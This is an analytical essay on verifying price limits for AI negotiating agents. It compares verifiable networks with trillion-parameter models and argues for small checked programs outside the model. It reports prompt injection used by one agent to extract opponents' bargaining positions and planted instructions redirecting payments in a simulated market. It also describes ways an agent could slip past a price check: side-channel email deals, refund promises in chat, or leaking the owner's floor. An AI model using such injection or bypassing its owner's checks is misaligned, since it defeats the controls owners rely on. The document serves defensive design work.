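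A guarantee can cover every prompt if it comes from outside the network. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) adds a small guide model that is trained only on text about the permitted topic and never sees the user's prompt. The system releases a reply only if the main model's probability for it is at most a fixed multiple of the guide's. Suppose the limit is a factor of 4 per token and the guide gives a ten-token reply a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰. With one attempt, the system produces this reply with probability at most 4¹⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, whatever the prompt. This bound is deterministic, but it applies to one reply at a time. There are too many forbidden replies to add up their bounds, so Emde and colleagues check a finite list of examples.

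The guide ignores the prompt, so it gives the seller's reply "Accept" the same probability whether the offer is 130 dollars, which the seller should accept, or 60 dollars, which it should not. The owner could require the seller to repeat the price when it accepts, but then a simple price filter would be enough.

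## Deployed negotiating agents compared with the largest verified networks

Companies that let AI agents spend real money already put checks outside the model. Since November 2026, some of OpenAI's always-on personal agents, called Dots, have been able to pay for things through ChatGPT Wallet. Every purchase requires a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with, for example, a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a stand-in card number for the payment only after this approval.

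While this rule lasts, the owner can still reject a bad price that the agent has agreed to. But OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents complete purchases without approving each one, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), Visa and OpenAI are planning spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. Ordinary software can enforce all of these without access to the model's weights.

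### Agents that haggle

Buying through the wallet is shopping rather than haggling, because businesses keep control of their prices. The closest thing to a field trial of haggling took place among Anthropic's own staff. In the experiment that Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what manner. Their answers became the instructions for their agents, which then traded on the office's Slack for a week without asking anyone for approval. In the run whose deals counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees handed over the goods. (A footnote adds that this is not how Anthropic thinks companies should deploy agents.)

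The agents bargained in plain language, without a fixed protocol. In one example, a seller asked $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer suggested $55, and they settled on $65. The exchange took five messages, from the buyer's advertisement to the agreement. Anthropic reports prices and satisfaction ratings but not how many agents broke their owner's limit.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, collected far more negotiations, about 120,000. They had 253 people write instructions for agents, then let every agent bargain with every other over a chair, a tenancy and a job. Every agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, which means planting commands in a message so that the model reading it obeys them, to get opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions. The person who wrote this agent worked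 for a company that sells negotiation software to large corporations. The simulated buyers in TERMS-Bench never search for such messages, but people who wanted to win a competition did, so a realistic set D has to include them.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested manipulation more systematically in a simulated market where up to 100 buying agents deal with 300 businesses, also run by agents. The agents chat in free text, but order proposals and payments are structured commands. In some runs, a business added fake awards, invented reviews or planted instructions to its description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. With GPT-4o and two small open models, planted instructions often redirected every payment to the manipulator. A spending cap would not necessarily have stopped those payments, because a manipulator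 can charge an ordinary price.

Only a few experiments count how often agents break their price limits, and the rates are low, at most 2.3% for Bergemann and colleagues' sellers and for the agents in TERMS-Bench. A breach does not always lead to a bad sale, because the buyer may reject the offer. Zhang and colleagues gave each of their 13 agents 600 episodes in which no price could suit both sides. Twelve agents closed no deals, and Qwen3.6-Plus closed one. The seller's specification still counts a rejected offer as a breach if it breaks the limit, because the buyer could have accepted it.

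Negotiations between agents are short. In the supply-chain experiments of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), they lasted about three rounds on average, and 98% to 99% ended in agreement. TERMS-Bench allows up to ten rounds, and the agent writes one structured reply in each. An agent therefore makes about three to ten calls to its model per deal, not counting any calls to search the web or look up a product.

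### Sizes and context lengths

Verifying a network requires its weights, and developers of closed models seldom publish even the number of weights. OpenAI has not released a parameter count for GPT-4o-mini, which bargained in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, and Anthropic has not released one for Claude Opus 4.5, which bargained in Project Deal. Only the developers could try to verify these models.

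Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its size is public. Many of these models' names include the number of parameters in billions. Bansal and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, and the agents in TERMS-Bench include Gemma-4-31B. Kimi K2, one of the largest open models, has about a trillion parameters in 61 layers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in 2025, and a later version, Kimi-K2.6, is also one of the agents in TERMS-Bench.

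A model's context length is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. GPT-2's is 1,024 and Kimi K2's is about 128,000. Bansal and colleagues extended Qwen3-14B's from about 32,000 to 131,072 because the record of an agent's searches, messages and payments grows long. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of that length has roughly 680,000 digits.

### The comparison

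The table compares the vision transformers from the 2026 competition, GPT-2 small, and a selling agent built on a model the size of Kimi K2. The layer and parameter counts are for whole models, but the GPT-2 proofs cover only parts of the model.

| | Vision transformer | GPT-2 small | Selling agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | up to 76,000 | 124 million | 1 trillion |
| Layers | 2 or 3 | 12 | 61 |
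| Input length | 4 or 16 image patches | 8 to 22 tokens in the attention proofs | up to 128,000 tokens |
| Input set | one image, each colour value changed by up to 1/255 | tiny changes to the vectors for one text | every conversation |
| Property | the label stays the same | for example, one head still attends most to the same token | no commitment below 100 dollars |
| Model calls per deal | no deal, one run per image | no deal, part of one run | about 3 to 10 |
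| Proved so far | 123 of 200 images by the best reliable verifier | parts of the model | nothing about the whole network |

A trillion parameters is about 13 million times the size of the larger vision transformer and about 8,000 times the size of GPT-2 small.

The second ratio makes the gap look much smaller than it is, because nobody has proved anything about GPT-2 as a whole. The proof covers whether a head in GPT-2's first layer attends most to a particular token, which depends on the head's query and key weights. There are 2 × 768 × 64 of these, or about 98,000. A trillion-parameter agent has about 10 million times as many weights. GPT-2 is therefore no closer to a current agent than the vision transformers are, if we count only the part that the proof covers.

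### Why parameter counts mislead

The ratios may also overstate the gap, because Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token. Each of its larger layers contains hundreds of small networks called experts, and a small scoring step called a router picks a few of them for each token. If only those 32 billion parameters count, the ratios drop to about 420,000 for the vision transformer and 260 for GPT-2.

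A verifier would not get the full benefit of this, because it has to cover a whole set of inputs, and different inputs can send a token to different experts. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the input can replace one with the other, and the output jumps, as it does in the competition's traffic-sign networks.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, as the competition's proofs about VGGNet16 showed. That image classifier has more parameters than GPT-2 small.

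Other differences between the columns make the problem harder than the ratios suggest. One is the number of attention scores the verifier has to bound. An attention head has 256 scores for an input of 16 patches. For a conversation of 4,000 tokens, where each token attends to itself and everything before it, the head has about 8 million, or 31,000 times as many. At Kimi K2's full context length, it has about 8 billion. The number of scores can grow this way while the number of parameters stays the same, since the same weights produce all the scores.

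Depth also makes verification harder. In one series of small text models, each added layer reduced the radius that linear bound propagation could certify by about 40%. If that rate held from 3 layers to 61, the radius would shrink by a factor of about 7 trillion. This is a pessimistic guess, because a method using zonotopes lost less of the radius with each layer, but nobody has shown that any method keeps useful bounds over 61 layers of attention.

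A model call also runs the network once for each token it generates, whereas the vision transformer runs only once. If the seller makes three calls and writes 300 tokens in each, most of them private reasoning, it runs the network 900 times for one deal. Each run takes the tokens produced by earlier runs as input.

The most important difference is between the input sets, and it cannot be expressed as a ratio. The verified region around an image contains only pictures that look alike, whereas the set of all conversations includes ones in which the buyer offers 60 dollars, offers 600 dollars or plants commands, and the seller should respond differently to each. A faster computer with more memory would help to certify a larger network on small regions, but it would not by itself extend a proof about one small region to all conversations.

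### What an agent adds to its weights

Even a complete proof about an agent's weights would cover only a fixed function from text to scores. The agent also has other parts, which its developer or owner can change at any time.

The instructions are the simplest example. The 253 people in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition all used the same weights, but their agents behaved very differently. In Project Deal, one employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy, and the agent did. Because instructions are part of the model's input, either the set D has to include every instruction an owner might give, or the verifier has to repeat the proof for each owner.

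Tools expose an agent to text from third parties. In Project Vend, an earlier experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office with tools that included web search and email. A seller like this reads web pages and supplier emails as well as the buyer's messages, and any of them could contain a planted command. Dots have even more possible sources of such text, since they can connect to over 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement.

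The same announcement describes Dots as continuously learning from feedback. If an agent stores what it learns as text and rereads it later, that text becomes part of the input, and the verifier has to cover everything it could contain, including notes from earlier negotiations with the same buyer. If the developer instead retrains the network on the feedback, the old proof no longer applies because the weights have changed.

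Model updates cause the same problem on a larger scale. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI had delayed that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a day earlier. A proof that took months could be out of date by the time it was finished. Changing the model can change prices a lot, even when the people and goods stay the same. In Project Deal, the broken folding bike sold for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 represented the seller. In another run with the same buyer and seller, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sold it for $38.

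An agent's decision also depends on how the software picks tokens. Vaccaro and colleagues ran their agents at a temperature of 0.20, which means the software divided all scores by 0.20 before applying softmax. Suppose "reject" scores 3 points higher than "accept". At a temperature of 1, the seller accepts with a probability of about 4.7%. At 0.20, the gap grows to 15 points and the probability falls to about one in 3 million.

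A temperature of zero removes random sampling, but rounding can still make two runs on the same text differ. Servers usually process requests from several customers together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. If this changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks early in its private reasoning, everything after it may change. A certificate for a deployed agent would have to show that the chosen token leads by more than the rounding error at every step that affects the outcome, or cover every text the model could write after either token in a near tie.

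### A price floor in ordinary code

An owner who cares only about the price can avoid all of these problems by proving the floor about a small program instead of the model. The model proposes a command, and the program decides whether it takes effect:

- It carries out an offer if the price is at least 100 dollars.
- It carries out an acceptance if the buyer's standing offer is at least 100 dollars.
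- It passes chat messages on to the buyer.
- It blocks everything else.

The proof that no sale falls below 100 dollars is short. A sale happens only when the buyer accepts an offer from the seller, which passed the first rule, or the seller accepts an offer from the buyer, which passed the second. In both cases the price is at least 100 dollars. If the program stores prices as whole cents, rounding cannot affect the comparison.

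This argument does not depend on the buyer's words or the model's instructions, memory or weights, so it holds for conversations of any length, including those with planted commands, and still holds after a model update. The program also makes a comparison that language models sometimes get wrong. In one transcript in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a seller with a cost of 23.24 dollars starts its private reasoning by calling an offer of 25 dollars too low, then corrects itself. If the seller had instead reasoned its way into accepting an offer below cost, only a check outside the model would have stopped the sale.

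*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) develops this design for agents in general. The model proposes each action, and a small program makes the final decision on it. The proofs are written in Lean 4, a programming language whose compact core, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. A certificate's validity does not depend on the model's weights, its prompt or the random draws, although the certificate may rest on stated assumptions about the data that the model supplies.

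Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the program carries it out, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. If every step's postcondition guarantees the next step's precondition, the proofs for the individual steps combine into a proof about the whole sequence. This helps when checking each action separately is not enough. Suppose the seller may also give refunds of up to 25 dollars. It could sell for 110 dollars, refund 25 and keep only 85, although both actions passed their own checks. The owner can prevent this by allowing a refund only if it leaves at least 100 dollars. The sale brings in at least 100 dollars and every permitted refund leaves at least that much, so the owner still has at least 100 dollars after any number of refunds.

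Koomullil tested such checks on agents working with files in a closed test environment. The Lean-checked program blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions. A conventional list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%, and without any check every unsafe action went through. The Lean-checked program did not block any legitimate deletions or similar actions, but its 67% block rate fell well short of the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance.

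The program let the missing third through because its written conditions did not describe those actions as unsafe. This is not a sign that Lean accepted a false proof. Koomullil points out that developers can use the log to find which conditions need extending. Albarghouthi remarks that specifying the right property is harder than checking it, and this applies to small programs as well as to networks. A price floor is easier to write down than a list of everything an agent might do to a computer's files, so a seller's program should do better than 67% on price. But the owner would still have to anticipate refunds, free accessories, foreign currencies and two-for-one sales.

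The program must also be the only way to make a sale. An agent with its own computer, an email account and thousands of connected apps could agree to 60 dollars by email without issuing an offer command. The proof about the program would still be correct, but it would not cover that sale. The owner therefore has to restrict the agent's tools, which makes the agent less useful.

### What the price check does not cover

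The third rule passes chat messages on unchecked. A selling agent could issue an offer at 100 dollars and promise in the chat to refund 20 dollars after delivery. No command carries out the refund, so the program treats this as a sale at 100 dollars. Whether the agent's owner has to pay the refund is a legal question, but the buyer has a written promise and a reason to insist on it. In Project Deal, where agents bargained in plain language, such promises would have been easy to make.

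Messages can also give away information. In one test in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent sells a used car with an asking price of 15,000 dollars and a floor of 12,000. The agent fails if it names the floor, admits that it has one or reveals that the owner is keen to sell. Even replying that it can neither confirm nor deny a minimum counts as a failure. A price check would catch none of these failures. A buyer who learns the floor can offer 12,000 dollars, and the sale goes through with the owner up to 3,000 dollars worse off.

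This also happens outside tests. One agent in Project Deal, which was allowed to buy itself a present for less than 5 dollars, offered 3 dollars for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned the 5-dollar limit in the same message. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for replying late and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Neither agent broke a price limit.

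An owner could also check the text itself. In a check that Koomullil describes, a language model splits an answer into separate claims and judges whether the available documents support or contradict each one. The checked program then adds up the weight of the contradicted claims and blocks the answer if the total is too high. In a test on a question-answering dataset, this caught all the planted contradictions and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of sound answers to catch as many. These figures come from the fifth version of the test, after changes to the hypotheses in earlier versions, so they may somewhat overstate how well the check works.

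For the seller, the documents could be the owner's instructions and the terms of the listing. But Lean proves only that the program combines the language model's judgments correctly. If the model classifies "I could see 95 working" as small talk and the buyer takes it as an offer, the certificate is valid even though the seller has made an offer. Koomullil lists such judgments as assumptions of the proof. An unverified network is again used for the hard part, which is deciding what a sentence commits someone to.

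A buying agent can also buy the wrong thing while staying within its budget. In Project Deal, Claude bought one participant a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In Magentic Marketplace, agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, even though a better one might have arrived a moment later. An owner could write a rule against duplicates or require at least three proposals before a payment. But someone has to think of each rule first, and nobody knows how to write one for a preference such as "something my sister would like".

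The buyer also learns nothing about the model from the price check, since the proof holds whether or not the model keeps trying to sell for 60 dollars. A buyer who reads the proof learns that this program will not complete a sale below 100 dollars, provided the owner runs it. The buyer cannot tell how the model would act in a market without the program, or whether it will keep a promise that the program has no rule about. Learning that from the weights would require a proof about the network itself.
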